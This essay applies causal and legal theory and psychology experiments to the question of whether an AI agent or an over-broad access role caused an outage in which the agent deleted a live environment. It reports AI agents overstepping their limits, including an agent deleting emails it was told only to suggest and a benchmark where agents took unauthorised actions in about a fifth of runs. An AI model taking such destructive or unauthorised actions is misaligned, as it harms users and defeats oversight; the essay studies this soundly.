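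1. Define the harm, for example "deletes a live environment".
2. Fix the configuration: the task, the permissions, the tools, the approvals and the information available.
3. Choose the reference actor before seeing any results.
4. Give the agent and the reference actor the same tasks many times, in a copy of the system where a deletion does no real damage.
5. Compare how often each one causes the harm.

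If *H* is the harm and *K* the configuration, the last step compares P(*H* | agent, *K*) with P(*H* | substitute, *K*).

Keeping the information the same is harder than it sounds. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked an open-source agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. Her inbox was too large for the agent's working memory, and the instruction to wait seems to have been lost while the agent was compressing the inbox to fit. The agent then started deleting emails.

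The result of this test depends on whether the human stand-in knows the rule that the agent forgot. A person who knew it would almost certainly have waited, so the test would attribute the deletions to the agent. If the person had never heard the rule, they might well have started deleting too, and the fault would then lie in the software that compresses the agent's memory, which is part of its configuration. But a customer choosing between this product and a human assistant will reasonably count the forgetting against the product, so an investigator has to say which comparison they are making.

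Rates per task also leave out volume. Suppose an agent deletes environments as often per task as an engineer does, but completes fifty times as many tasks. The company will lose fifty times as many environments to the agent, even though the substitution test shows no difference between the agent and the engineer.

### Two readings of "could occur"

Amazon's remark, read literally, is only about the misconfigured role. It is true, since anyone's role can be too broad, but it doesn't show what an engineer would have done with the extra access.

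Suppose instead that Amazon meant the outage itself. The claim might then be one of possibility, that the chance of a person or another tool causing such an outage is above zero:

P(*H* | substitute, *K*) > 0

Showing that an engineer could have made the same mistake does nothing to clear the agent. Engineers do sometimes delete live systems by mistake, but that would still be true if an engineer did so once in 10,000 tasks and the agent once in 50.

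Or the claim might be one of equal probability:

P(*H* | substitute, *K*) = P(*H* | agent, *K*)

If this were true, giving the job to an engineer would not have made the outage less likely, and Amazon could fairly say that using an AI had added nothing to the risk. This is the only reading that exonerates the AI, and only in a limited sense, because the deletion would still be a cause of the outage, just as an engineer's deletion would have been.

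Amazon's wording supports only the claim of possibility. It came closest to the stronger claim when it told reporters that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, but it gave no rates.

Reason also shifts from "would" to "could". Johnston asked whether a substitute was *likely* to have behaved differently, but when Reason restates the test for his decision tree, he asks whether an equally competent person "could" make the same kind of error, or has made it. Almost any error passes that version, because competent people have made nearly every mistake at some time, so Johnston's stricter wording is more useful for an AI agent.

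### Rather than whom?

The result of the test depends on who or what takes the agent's place. The theory of causation in Schaffer's *Causal Contextualism* helps to explain why. On this theory, causal claims contain hidden contrasts, so "*c* caused *e*" is short for "*c* rather than *c\** caused *e* rather than *e\**". As a rule of thumb, the longer claim is true if *e\** would have happened had *c\** happened.

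Schaffer's example is a railway switch with three settings. "Broken" sends the train to disaster, "local" sends it slowly to the station, and "express" sends it quickly to the same station. Someone sets the switch to local, and the passengers arrive. Compared with broken, the local setting caused them to arrive, but compared with express it only caused them to arrive slowly rather than quickly, because they would have arrived either way. What actually happened is the same in both comparisons.

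Now put different substitutes in an agent's place after it has deleted an environment:

- A careful engineer would have checked what depended on the environment and left it alone. Using the agent rather than this engineer caused the loss.
- A hurried engineer at the end of a long shift would have rebuilt it too. Using the agent rather than this engineer made no difference.
- A fixed script does whatever its author wrote. If it can only restart the service, it could not have deleted anything. If it rebuilds the environment after every fault, it would have caused the same loss, and would go on to cause others that the agent might avoid.
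- Another AI model shows only whether this model is worse than that one. If both delete the environment, that does not clear AI in general, because the two may share the tendency.

Not all philosophers accept hidden contrasts. David Lewis held that every contributing factor is a cause, and that context affects only which causes are worth mentioning. Schaffer replies that people call a claim with the wrong contrast false, rather than true but irrelevant. An investigator does not need to settle this, because both sides can agree that the railway switch made a difference compared with one setting but not compared with another.

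In *Contrastive causation in the law* (2010), Schaffer argues that courts implicitly compare what the defendant did with a specific alternative. Weber and De Bal explain in *Contrastive Causation in Genetics and in Physics* (2015) that this alternative is lawful conduct. They repeat Schaffer's example of a lifeguard who naps on duty while a boy drowns. The nap caused the drowning if the alternative was paying attention, but not if it was wandering off to smoke a cigarette. No court would be interested in the second comparison, because the lifeguard would have been neglecting his duty either way.

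The outcome must also be compared with a specific alternative. In another of Schaffer's examples, a man without a medical licence operates on a patient, who dies. A court would want to know whether the patient would otherwise have lived for another forty years or died the same day. Likewise, if a substitute would have left the environment intact but the service would have been down for just as long, using the agent caused the loss of the environment but did not prolong the outage.

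For an AI agent, the counterpart of lawful conduct is the conduct of a competent professional who follows the company's rules, which is a sensible substitute in a dispute about fault. A company deciding whether to keep using the agent needs to compare it with whoever would otherwise do the work, including tired engineers. Values and purposes guide the choice of substitute, but the comparison itself is factual. Amazon's "any developer tool" covers everything from a restart script to a rival AI agent, so Amazon would have to name one before anybody could test the claim of equal probability.

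### An invented example

The figures in this example are invented. A company gives the same 1,000 repair tasks to an AI agent and to a careful engineer. Each does all the tasks twice, once with a broad role and once with a narrow role that does not permit deletion. The table shows how many live environments each deletes.

| | Agent | Careful engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Broad role | 20 | 1 |
| Narrow role | 0 | 0 |

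The company used the agent with the broad role and lost 20 environments. Narrowing the role would have prevented all 20 losses, or 100%. Replacing the agent with the engineer would have prevented 19, or 95%, which brings the total to 195%.

The total exceeds 100% because most of the losses depended on both the broad role and the agent. Either change would have prevented those losses, so both percentages include them. Someone who blames the permissions and someone who blames the AI can therefore each accurately cite a figure of 95% or more.

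People who want shares that add up to 100% can use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing the gains from cooperation. The calculation starts with the engineer and the narrow role, which produce no deletions. It then introduces the broad role and the agent one at a time. If the broad role comes first, it adds 1 deletion, and the agent then adds 19. If the agent comes first, it adds none, and the broad role then adds 20. Each factor's share is its average over the two orders:

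*Role*: (1 + 20) / 2 = 10.5

*Agent*: (19 + 0) / 2 = 9.5

The shares add up to 20, as they should. The nearly even split comes mostly from the method. One deletion happens even without the agent, so the method assigns it entirely to the role. The other 19 require both the agent and the role, so the method divides them equally between the two.

Giving the two orders equal weight is an assumption, and a company's history may be a reason to favor one of them. If engineers had worked with the broad role for years before the agent arrived, it would be natural to say that the agent added 19 deletions to the 1 that was already occurring. If the agent had been working safely with a narrow role until someone broadened it, it would be natural to attribute all 20 to the role.

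The shares also depend on how many factors the analyst lists. Suppose a second person's review would have stopped every deletion, and the analyst adds the missing review as a third factor. The agent adds deletions only when the broad role and the missing review both come before it, which happens in a third of the possible orders. Its share falls to 19 / 3, or about 6.3, and the role and the missing review get about 6.8 each. The agent's behavior is the same as before, but its share has fallen by a third because the analyst described the configuration in more detail. A company could play down the AI's part by listing every safeguard it had left out.

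Finally, the shares depend on which substitute we use. The next table keeps the agent's 20 deletions and gives invented figures for four substitutes with the broad role. As before, nobody can delete anything with the narrow role.

| Substitute | Its deletions | Prevented by replacing the agent | Agent's share | Role's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful engineer | 1 | 19 | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Hurried engineer | 10 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
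| Another model | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Script that often rebuilds | 50 | −30 | −15 | 35 |

The agent's share ranges from nearly half to below zero, although its behaviour is the same in every row. The negative share in the last row means the company would have lost more environments with the script than with the agent. A percentage such as "the AI was 47.5% responsible" is therefore meaningless unless the substitute, the starting point and the list of factors are given with it. The two-by-two table is more informative than any single number taken from it.

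### Was the agent necessary?

The table gives rates over many tasks, but a dispute is usually about one incident. Suppose that the agent, working with the broad role, has deleted a particular environment. How likely is it that the careful engineer would not have done so? Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this the probability of necessity. The formula for the effect of a misleading prompt, known as the excess fraction, can be applied here too:

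(20 − 1) / 20 = 19/20 = 95%

Tian and Pearl show that the excess fraction equals the probability of necessity if two conditions hold.

The first assumption, exogeneity, is that who got a task had nothing to do with how dangerous the task was. This holds in the invented example because the agent and the engineer did the same tasks. It may well fail in a company's ordinary records. Suppose managers send the messiest repairs to the agent, and the engineer would have deleted 5 environments per 1,000 on those repairs instead of 1. The right figure is then (20 − 5) / 20, or 75%.

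The second condition is monotonicity, which here means that the engineer would not have deleted the environment on any task that the agent handled safely. If the engineer's one deletion came on such a task, the engineer would have avoided all 20 of the agent's deletions, and the probability of necessity would be 100%. Without monotonicity, the excess fraction is only a lower bound, so the probability of necessity is between 95% and 100%.

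Monotonicity is doubtful for AI agents, which tend to make different mistakes from people. But if it fails, the probability that the agent was necessary can only be higher, so an investigator who has fair rates for both actors can still put it at 95% or more. Tian and Pearl note that courts have often required a harm to be more than twice as common with the suspected cause as without it. When the first condition holds, doubling the rate guarantees a probability of at least 50% that the cause was necessary. The agent in the example far exceeds the courts' threshold when compared with the careful engineer, since it deletes environments 20 times as often, but only just reaches it when compared with the hurried engineer.

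This reasoning assumes a fixed answer to what each actor would have done on each task. A language model's output is partly random, so there may be no fixed answer. In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) study mechanisms that remain random even when every cause is known. In the simplest case, no hidden factor affects the results, so we can't infer anything about what the engineer would have done from what the agent did. The probability of necessity is then the chance that the engineer avoids a deletion, which is 99.9%.

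Real tasks have hidden factors, such as a confusing error message that would mislead anyone. Watson and Beckers show that, without further assumptions, random mechanisms leave the same range of possible values as fixed ones. In the invented example, that range is again 95% to 100%.

The other model in the table deletes 20 environments per 1,000, the same rate as the agent, so the excess fraction is 0. Yet in the simplest random case, the probability of necessity is 98%, because the other model would have avoided a deletion in 98 attempts out of 100. A second attempt by the same agent would have done just as well. The 98% therefore reflects the bad luck of one run, and judging whether this agent is more dangerous than another requires comparing their rates. If the claim of equal probability is true, an AI's defenders can say that the AI did not raise the risk, but they cannot say that the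 same outage would have happened anyway.

### Simulated drivers

Regulators and companies already run a substitution test on automated cars, using a computer model as the human driver. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, uses a "competent and careful" human driver as the benchmark for which collisions a system should be able to prevent. In its guidance, when another car cuts in, the model driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the risk, another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach full braking, at about three-quarters of the acceleration due to gravity. If this driver would also have crashed, the collision counts as unpreventable.

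The self-driving car company Waymo uses a reference driver called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". In 2022 Waymo published simulations based on fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. It put NIEON, and then its own driving software, in place of a driver who had to respond to someone else's dangerous move. NIEON avoided 62.5% of the crashes and reduced the risk of serious injury by 84%. Waymo's software avoided 75% and reduced the risk by 93%.

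These tests follow the procedure closely, because they fix the road, the speeds and the other car's movements, and change only the driver. NIEON is also a demanding substitute, because it is never drunk or distracted, as real drivers sometimes are. The regulation's driver may be less demanding. Its reaction times are constants, whereas a good human driver may notice trouble building up and slow down before the other car cuts in. If those times are too long, the regulation excuses collisions that a careful person would have avoided.

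Waymo's result has other weaknesses. The company built both the car's software and the reference driver, and ran the simulations itself. More seriously, every case was a crash that a human driver had failed to avoid, so the set cannot include situations that people handle easily and the software does not. The set also tests only how well the software responds to other people's mistakes, and an automated car may make mistakes that no human driver would.

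A reference engineer would be much harder to build than a reference driver. Braking for a car that cuts in involves a few reaction times and a braking force, while repairing a faulty service involves reading logs, guessing what the boss wants and deciding whether to ask. For now, the reference actor for an AI agent would have to be a real person.

### How often agents exceed their authority

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some figures for the agent's side of the comparison by testing how often agents do things their users have not authorised. The researchers collected 44 real cases of agents overstepping and expanded them into 286 tasks in ten areas of work and private life. Each task specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing the job, and which actions would exceed the user's authorisation. In one task, the user asks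 the agent to diagnose a programming error and allows it to consult a forum, but does not authorise it to post a reply from the user's account.

The test environment deliberately did not block the forbidden actions, so the agents' access permissions went beyond what their users had authorised, as Kiro's reportedly did. Every task could be completed without overstepping, and the agent could contact a simulated user at any time. Zhang and colleagues ran four models at two levels of reasoning effort in three harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work), for a total of 24 combinations and 6,864 runs. Another AI model judged the results, and it agreed with a human annotator on 97 of 100 runs about whether the agent had overstepped.

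Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in its best combination to 26.6% for GLM 5.3 in its worst. More reasoning made almost no difference overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. In matched pairs of tasks, agents exceeded their authority in 17.9% of runs when doing so would cause direct harm and 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance.

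The study also shows the effect of substituting one model for another, since each model did the same tasks in the same harnesses. Averaged over all its runs, GLM 5.3 overstepped 23.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 15.4%, so replacing the first with the second would have removed about a third of the oversteps. The harness mattered less on average, with rates between 18.1% and 19.7%, but it mattered a good deal for some models, so the model and its configuration acted together. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, overstepped in 13.5% of runs in OpenAI's harness and 18.9% in Anthropic's.

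In 87 matched pairs, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or a tempting shortcut (23.5% of runs), than under prompt injections (17.6%). A confusing task may therefore explain an incident better than an attack would.

Zhang and colleagues started from cases in which an agent had already gone too far, and built each task around some pressure to do so, so the 19.2% doesn't measure how often agents overstep in everyday use. Waymo had the reverse selection problem, because its cases were ones in which people had failed. An untested substitute would have an advantage in either set. Zhang and colleagues' runs were also short, with a limit of 35 steps. Their tasks range from travel bookings to school records, so most of the oversteps were nothing like deleting a live system.

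Zhang and colleagues did not give the tasks to people, and there seem to be no published figures for engineers doing the same jobs with the same permissions as the agents. SmarterArticles writes that a failure rate like this would end almost any other professional relationship. That claim compares the agents with people, but nobody has measured how often people fail at these tasks.

People might overstep more often than we assume. In one run, a user asked the AI agent to send a booking agent the dates of some performances. The AI also included the venue, the city, the ticket tier and a short memo. The human annotator counted this as overstepping, but the AI judge did not. Many human assistants would probably have included the venue and thought it helpful. If competent people often do what the benchmark counts as a violation, some of the 19.2% reflects how people normally fill in a vague request.

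On the other hand, people may be better at knowing when to ask. The agents in the study consulted the user before finishing in only 31.8% of runs. They overstepped in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. This does not prove that asking prevents overstepping, because the agents may have asked more often on easier tasks. In 68% of the runs where an agent both overstepped and contacted the user, it first made contact after the first overstep.

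The test environment already has much of what a human baseline needs, since a person could in principle take the model's place with the same instruction, tools and simulated user. If people overstepped in 10% of runs, a few hundred human runs would probably be enough to distinguish them from the agents. Rare disasters would require many more runs. If an engineer completed 3,000 repairs without deleting a live environment, that would show only that the true rate is probably below 1 in 1,000, the rate assumed in the invented example.

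## Choosing one cause when permission and choice are both causes

On the reported facts, the engineer's broad role and Kiro's deletion were both causes of the December outage. Amazon and the newspaper's sources each emphasized one of them. Philosophers call this causal selection, which means picking one of an event's many causes as "the" cause. Their usual example is a fire that starts when someone strikes a match. The fire needed both the match and oxygen, but nearly everyone says the match caused it and treats the oxygen as a background condition.

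Some philosophers think singling out one cause is only a habit of speech. Mill wrote that the real cause is the whole set of conditions, and that we have no right to call just one of them the cause. David Lewis called the practice "invidious discrimination". Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, defend it. They accept that the equations in a causal model are objective and treat the match and the oxygen alike. But people who say that X caused Y are often pointing at something to correct, and a list of every condition is useless for that. If this is right, choosing one cause is legitimate, but the choice depends on expectations and purposes as well as facts, so two people with the same facts can choose differently.

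### What was out of the ordinary

Hart and Honoré held that people pick the condition that departs from the normal course of things. People blame a fire on a lit match rather than on oxygen, because air always contains oxygen. The judgment changes if the fire breaks out in a laboratory chamber that technicians normally keep free of oxygen, because the oxygen is then abnormal. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, describes someone who leaves work at 5:30 as usual, meets unusually bad traffic and gets home ten minutes late. Leaving at 5:20 would have helped too, but people name the traffic as the cause.

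Halpern and Hitchcock turn this idea into a definition. A "world" assigns a value to every variable in the model, and *s* ⪰ *s′* means that world *s* is at least as normal as world *s′*. To show that something was a cause, an analyst must find a world, called a witness, in which it is different and the harm does not happen. They also require the witness to be at least as normal as the actual world. When several causes qualify, the best is the one with the most normal witness.

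In the actual outage, the role was broad, the agent deleted the environment and nobody reviewed the deletion. The witness for the role is a world where the role is narrow but the agent still tries to delete the environment. The witness for the deletion is a world where the role is still broad but the agent leaves the environment alone. If broad roles are routine and agents hardly ever delete live systems, the second world is more normal and the deletion is the better candidate. The role is the better candidate if broad roles are rare and any tool might issue a bad command. Amazon treats the broad access as the surprise, which fits this second ordering. The two sides could therefore agree on every equation in the model and still name different causes.

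"Normal" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen, and for AI agents the two can differ. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, agents exceeded their authority in about a fifth of runs, so overstepping was fairly common even though the user had never authorised it. Over-broad roles may be just as common in companies whose written policies forbid them. Halpern and Hitchcock leave open which meaning should count, and the researchers they cite disagree about which one affects people's judgments more.

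The law often settles the matter by choosing a standard. In Halpern's example of a seat belt that breaks in a crash, a court could judge the belt a cause of the death if it fell short of the legal standard. If it met the standard and broke under extreme force, people would blame the circumstances of the crash. An investigator could likewise compare a role with the access policy in force on the day of the incident. The date matters because Amazon made peer review mandatory for production access only after the outage, and judging the December set-up by the later rule would make it look more unusual than it was.

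An investigator also has to be able to apply the standard before knowing the cause. "No one deletes a live environment without a second approval" can be applied this way. "Agents must not cause outages" can't, because the investigator would first have to know whether the agent caused the outage.

Halpern admits that normality gives the modeller a lot of freedom. Anyone can remove a cause from the list by declaring the actual world more normal than every witness for that cause. A company could rule out a broad role as a cause by calling such roles its standard practice, and a developer could rule out the deletion by calling occasional deletions normal for agents. Investigators can partly check these claims by using access records to count the roles that permit deletion and repeated runs to measure how often an agent deletes things.

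### What someone could have controlled

People also tend to name whatever they could have changed. In *An Essay on Metaphysics* (1940), the philosopher R. G. Collingwood described a car that skids on a bend and overturns. For the driver, the cause is taking the corner too fast; for the county surveyor, the state of the road; and for the manufacturer, the design of the car.

A customer who rents an AI agent is like the driver. The customer can narrow the agent's role but cannot retrain the model, so it has good reason to call the permission the cause. For the model's developer, the choice is the cause worth naming, because the developer can train the model to ask before it runs a destructive command but cannot set every customer's roles. Amazon was in both positions in December and could have changed either the role or the model's training, so what it could control gives it no reason to name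 only the role.

Narrowing a role is usually quicker than changing a model's tendencies, which is a reason to fix the role first but not evidence that the role contributed more. If a company narrows one role after each incident and lists "permissions" as the cause in every report, it may never notice that the same agent keeps choosing the most drastic repair available.

### Can an AI's choice break the chain?

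The law has a stronger principle for choosing between an earlier cause and a later one. Suppose Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob throws a cigarette into it. If Bob was merely careless, Anne's spill is a cause of the fire. If Bob did it maliciously, the law traditionally holds that Anne did not cause the fire, because a free and deliberate act came between her spill and the harm. Lawyers call such an act an intervening cause that breaks the chain of causation, and a very improbable event can have the same effect.

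Halpern and Hitchcock reproduce this with their normality ranking, which treats carelessness as the least abnormal of the three faults, Anne's negligence as more abnormal, and malice as the most abnormal. Anne's negligence is then a better cause than Bob's carelessness but a worse one than his malice. In their model, the spill is still a cause when Bob is malicious, but a weaker one.

If an agent's deletion can break the causal chain as Bob's malice does, an over-broad permission counts little or not at all as a cause. The best argument for this starts from what people look for in a deliberate act. The agent had other options, and nobody forced it to pick deletion. It may have had information that the environment was live and an instruction not to touch it. It may even have written out its reasons before acting. These features don't require consciousness, and they distinguish the agent from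 a script that runs whatever its author wrote. A second argument relies on the rule about improbable events and doesn't depend on agency. A freak storm can break a causal chain, so an agent that wiped a database after being asked to correct a spelling mistake might break one too, if nobody had any reason to expect it.

However, Hart and Honoré's principle was about the acts of people. One reason to stop tracing causes at a free human act is that the person can answer for it. An AI agent cannot be sued or punished, so stopping at its choice would leave nobody to answer for the incident. That argument is about responsibility, and someone interested only in causes can set it aside. A second argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that the agent's choice came out of its training, its instructions and the task it was given. A misleading prompt contributes to an incident by influencing that choice,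 so it would be odd if the choice cancelled the prompt's contribution. An agent that deletes things at a steady rate under a given configuration looks more like a tool with a known defect than like a stranger who walks in with a cigarette.

Another reply works even if an AI's choice counts as free. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965), an influential summary of American law, holds that a later act, even a crime, does not relieve the earlier wrongdoer of liability if the likelihood of that act was one of the hazards that made the earlier conduct negligent. Companies limit access because whoever holds it may misuse it, by mistake or on purpose. That hazard is what makes granting an over-broad role careless, so the misuse can hardly excuse the person who granted the role.

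This reply seems right for most cases of excessive permission. Given how often agents overstep when a task gives them an incentive to, a company that lets an agent delete live systems cannot easily call a deletion unforeseeable. The reply is much weaker when someone set a sensible limit and the agent found a way around it, since that person had guarded against the hazard. The reply doesn't change the result of the but-for or NESS test in either case, but it does affect which cause to name and who should pay.

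The permission usually comes before the choice, sometimes by months, but Halpern and Hitchcock's account suggests that time alone doesn't make a cause weaker. In one of their examples, a match sets fire to rum on a ship, the fire destroys the ship, the insurer takes a large loss, and an unstable insurance executive kills himself. The match is a weaker cause of the suicide than the insurer's loss is, because the match leads to the suicide only if many unusual conditions also hold. In the outage, the broad role and the agent's deletion each led to harm only because the other was present and nobody reviewed the deletion. Since each depended on two other conditions, the role's earlier date is no reason to rank it lower.

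### Degrees of responsibility and blame

An investigator could give each cause a score instead of choosing one. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, introduced the degree of responsibility, which is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the cause decisive. In their standard example, an election, if a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is decisive, so *k* is 0 and each of those voters scores 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five voters would have to switch before any remaining vote became decisive, so each voter scores 1/6.

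In the outage, with a single safeguard missing, the role, the deletion and the missing review all score 1. If three separate credentials had each permitted the deletion, *k* would be 2 for each credential and each would score 1/3, while the deletion would still score 1. If instead two agents had shared one broad role and both issued the deletion at the same moment, each agent's deletion would score 1/2 and the role would score 1. The choice scores higher than the permission in the first case and lower in the second, although the agents are no more or less reckless and the access is no broader, because the score depends on how many substitutes each cause had in the incident.

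Halpern calls the formula naive and mentions others, such as 1/2^*k*, which would give each of the three credentials 1/4. The original formula has some experimental support as a description of how people divide responsibility in groups. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes a test by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. The formula predicted participants' ratings better than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far off each player's count was. Later work suggested that people also consider how many ways a contribution could become decisive.

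The formula is designed to ignore intentions and the other actions open to the person. That is a serious gap in a dispute about an AI's choice. A deletion gets the same score whether the agent chose it over five safe repairs or because nothing else would have worked.

Chockler and Halpern separately define an actor's degree of blame as its average degree of responsibility over all the situations it thought possible, weighted by how likely it thought each one was. In a firing squad of ten where one unknown rifle holds a live bullet, the shooter with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. If each shooter thinks all ten rifles are equally likely to hold the bullet, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

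In an invented example closer to the outage, an administrator is about to give an agent a broad role. She thinks there is a 2% chance that the agent will try to delete the live environment with nobody reviewing its work. The role would have a degree of responsibility of 1 in those situations and 0 in all others, so her degree of blame is 0.02. If she ignored test results that put the chance at 20%, her degree of blame is 0.2 when measured by what she should have known. Halpern notes that legal theories differ on whether to use what people believed, what they should have believed or what they believed afterwards. A court's choice among these can change her degree of blame, but not the role's degree of responsibility for the outage, which is 1.

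### How people choose

Psychologists have tested whether people follow these principles. In a study by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008), participants read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take the pens and professors are not, but both do. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left to write down an important message. Each participant rated their agreement with one of two statements from −3 to +3. The statement that Professor Smith caused the problem averaged 2.2, and the statement that the assistant caused it averaged −1.2, although the problem depended equally on both.

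When Justin Sytsma, Jonathan Livengood and David Rose repeated the experiment, the gap between the professor's and the assistant's ratings was less than half as large. On a scale from 1 to 7, the professor averaged 4.05, which is close to neutral, and the assistant averaged 2.51, according to Halpern and Hitchcock. In another version, the professor was also allowed to take pens. His rating fell to 3.0 and the assistant's rose to 3.53, even though the assistant had done the same thing in both versions.

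People judge one person's act to be less of a cause when another person's act breaks a rule, an effect that Jonathan Kominsky and colleagues (2015) call causal superseding. They found it when the outcome needed both acts, but not when either act would have been enough. In *Normality and Actual Causal Strength*, Thomas Icard, Kominsky and Knobe (2017) found that breaking a rule also changes how people rate the rule-breaking act itself. It makes the act seem more of a cause when the outcome needs both acts (joint causes), but less of a cause when either is enough (alternative causes).

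A broad role and a deletion are joint causes. If people judge them as they judged the pens, a company that stresses how badly someone misconfigured the role will make the agent's deletion seem less important, even if it says nothing about the deletion. Two duplicate credentials are alternative causes. In that case, a credential that broke company policy should, more surprisingly, seem less of a cause than one that followed it. Both predictions are tentative because they extend results about simple stories to much messier cases.

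Researchers disagree about what these ratings measure. In *Two types of typicality* (2012), Sytsma, Livengood and Rose distinguish what is typical for an individual from what is typical for a population. They argue that their results contradict the usual view of how statistical norms affect causal judgments and support a "responsibility view" of ordinary causal claims about agents. If they are right, someone who says "the AI caused it" may largely mean that the AI was at fault.

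### Drivers and automated cars

Awad, Levine and Bonnefon (2020) examined how people judge a human and a machine that share control. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a backup driver, either of which could be a person or a machine, and participants rated each driver from 0 to 100. In one kind of case, the main driver was on a safe course and the backup wrongly steered into the pedestrian. In these cases, the first study (786 participants) found that making the mistake added 64 points to a driver's rating, with no reliable difference between people and machines.

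In the other kind of case, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, so both had erred. Participants then rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine in each of the first two studies. The difference arose because they rated the machine lower when a person was also involved. As the main driver, the machine scored 68 with a machine backup but 57 with a human one. In the second study, 382 of the 779 participants judged cars with shared control.

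The effect was about 11 points among 375 people who read realistic newspaper articles, but only 2.6 points in a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. The direction was the same in all these studies, but a gap of 2.6 points out of 100 is too small to settle many arguments. The first three studies also combined ratings of blame and cause, so the 17-point effect does not show how much causal judgments alone shifted.

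In one possible history of the Kiro outage, the agent proposed the deletion and an engineer approved it, which resembles the second kind of case. Awad and colleagues' results suggest that people would then blame the agent less because an engineer could have stopped it. The researchers worry that juries would likewise blame car makers less, leaving them under too little pressure to improve their cars, and suggest that regulators may need to set the standards instead.

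### AI agents and the people who instruct them

The experiments closest to the dispute over Kiro are the five that Carro and Lagnado (2026) report in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, with online participants from Britain and the United States. In the first, 50 people read that a user had asked an AI system to make money and it had done so by hacking bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the AI at 80 as a cause and the user at 42. The standardised effect size was 0.78, meaning the average gap between the two ratings was 0.78 times the standard deviation of that gap.

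The second experiment, with about 160 people, varied how much the user had specified. When the user told the AI to hack the accounts, the user scored 82 and the AI 62 (effect size 0.52). When the user asked only for money and the AI chose the hacking, the AI scored 80 and the user 51 (effect size 0.69). Letting the AI choose the goal as well barely changed the scores (78 and 48, effect size 0.58). The ratings depended on whether the AI chose the harmful means, which the newspaper's sources alleged Kiro did.

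Participants also estimated how likely the harm would have been without each party. When the user had ordered the hacking, these estimates did not differ significantly between the user and the AI, but participants still rated the user as much more of a cause. This is a nearly pure case of causal selection, because participants favored one cause even though they thought the harm depended about equally on both.

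A third experiment swapped the roles, so an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. The table compares the causal ratings from the second and third experiments.

| What happened | Rating of the instructor | Rating of the one who hacked |
|---|---|---|
| A person orders the hack and an AI does it | 82 | 62 |
| An AI orders the hack and a person does it | 56 | 84 |
| A person asks for money and an AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
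| An AI asks for money and a person decides to hack | 27 | 93 |

People always scored higher than AI systems in the same position. The largest gap, 26 points, was between human and AI instructors who ordered the hack. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants saw the AI as less autonomous, since a person can refuse an order. This fits an earlier study they cite, in which both parties were human and the one who carried out the act generally counted as the cause.

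In the fourth experiment, the AI's developer had skipped security tests or ignored their results. Participants rated the developer as highly causal. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly changed their ratings of the AI. The fifth experiment described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, this description lowered the user's rating from 51 to 25, although the user had done the same thing. Like Shapley shares, these ratings depend on how many parts someone divides the story into.

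The two research programmes are reasonably consistent. People first look for whoever did something wrong. If only the AI did, they choose the AI, and if both the AI and a person did, they lean towards the person. If this pattern holds, readers who hear that an engineer had a badly misconfigured role would lean towards "user error", and readers who hear that an engineer made a routine request would lean towards the AI. Other results are more mixed. Carro and Lagnado cite a 2025 healthcare study in which people judged humans and AI about equally, and a 2025 study of everyday collaboration in which people held the AI more responsible.

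None of the five experiments tested an over-broad permission. They compared an AI with its user and its developer, but the dispute over Kiro also involves an access role that someone may have set up long before the incident. All five also described a crime, and people may judge a clumsy repair less harshly than a bank robbery.

Such experiments show how people describe the causes of events in a story. The researchers decide what happened in that story and what depended on what, so even a larger sample or a more realistic story would not provide evidence about what caused an actual outage. If 90% of participants named the AI, Amazon would learn a good deal about how customers or a jury might react, but nothing about whether a narrower role would have saved the environment. The findings matter in practice partly because courts often decide legal causation by common sense. Investigators can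 also use them to check for bias, by asking whether they would still name the engineer if the same instruction had come from another AI.

### The objection from systems safety

Some safety engineers, including Nancy Leveson of MIT, think that investigators should stop looking for "the" cause. An investigator who works backwards from an accident has to stop somewhere, and Leveson argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that the stopping point is largely arbitrary. Investigators tend to stop at a cause that is familiar, that they know how to fix, or that is politically acceptable to name. Very often that is the person closest to the accident. Once they have a culprit, they stop asking why that person's action made sense at the time.

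Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. People and machines at several levels must enforce limits on the level below, and an accident shows that this control was inadequate. For an outage like Amazon's, an investigator would ask what should have stopped the agent from deleting a live environment, what information the agent had about that environment, how much of its plan the engineer could see, and why nobody noticed that the role was too broad. The answers might lead to changes to the model, the approval screen and the way the company audits its roles. A report that names a single cause, such as "misconfigured access controls" or "rogue AI", supports only one of these changes.

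This objection is hard to answer when the goal is prevention. Controllability and abnormality are both reasonable ways to choose what to fix first, but an investigator can use either as an excuse to stop early.

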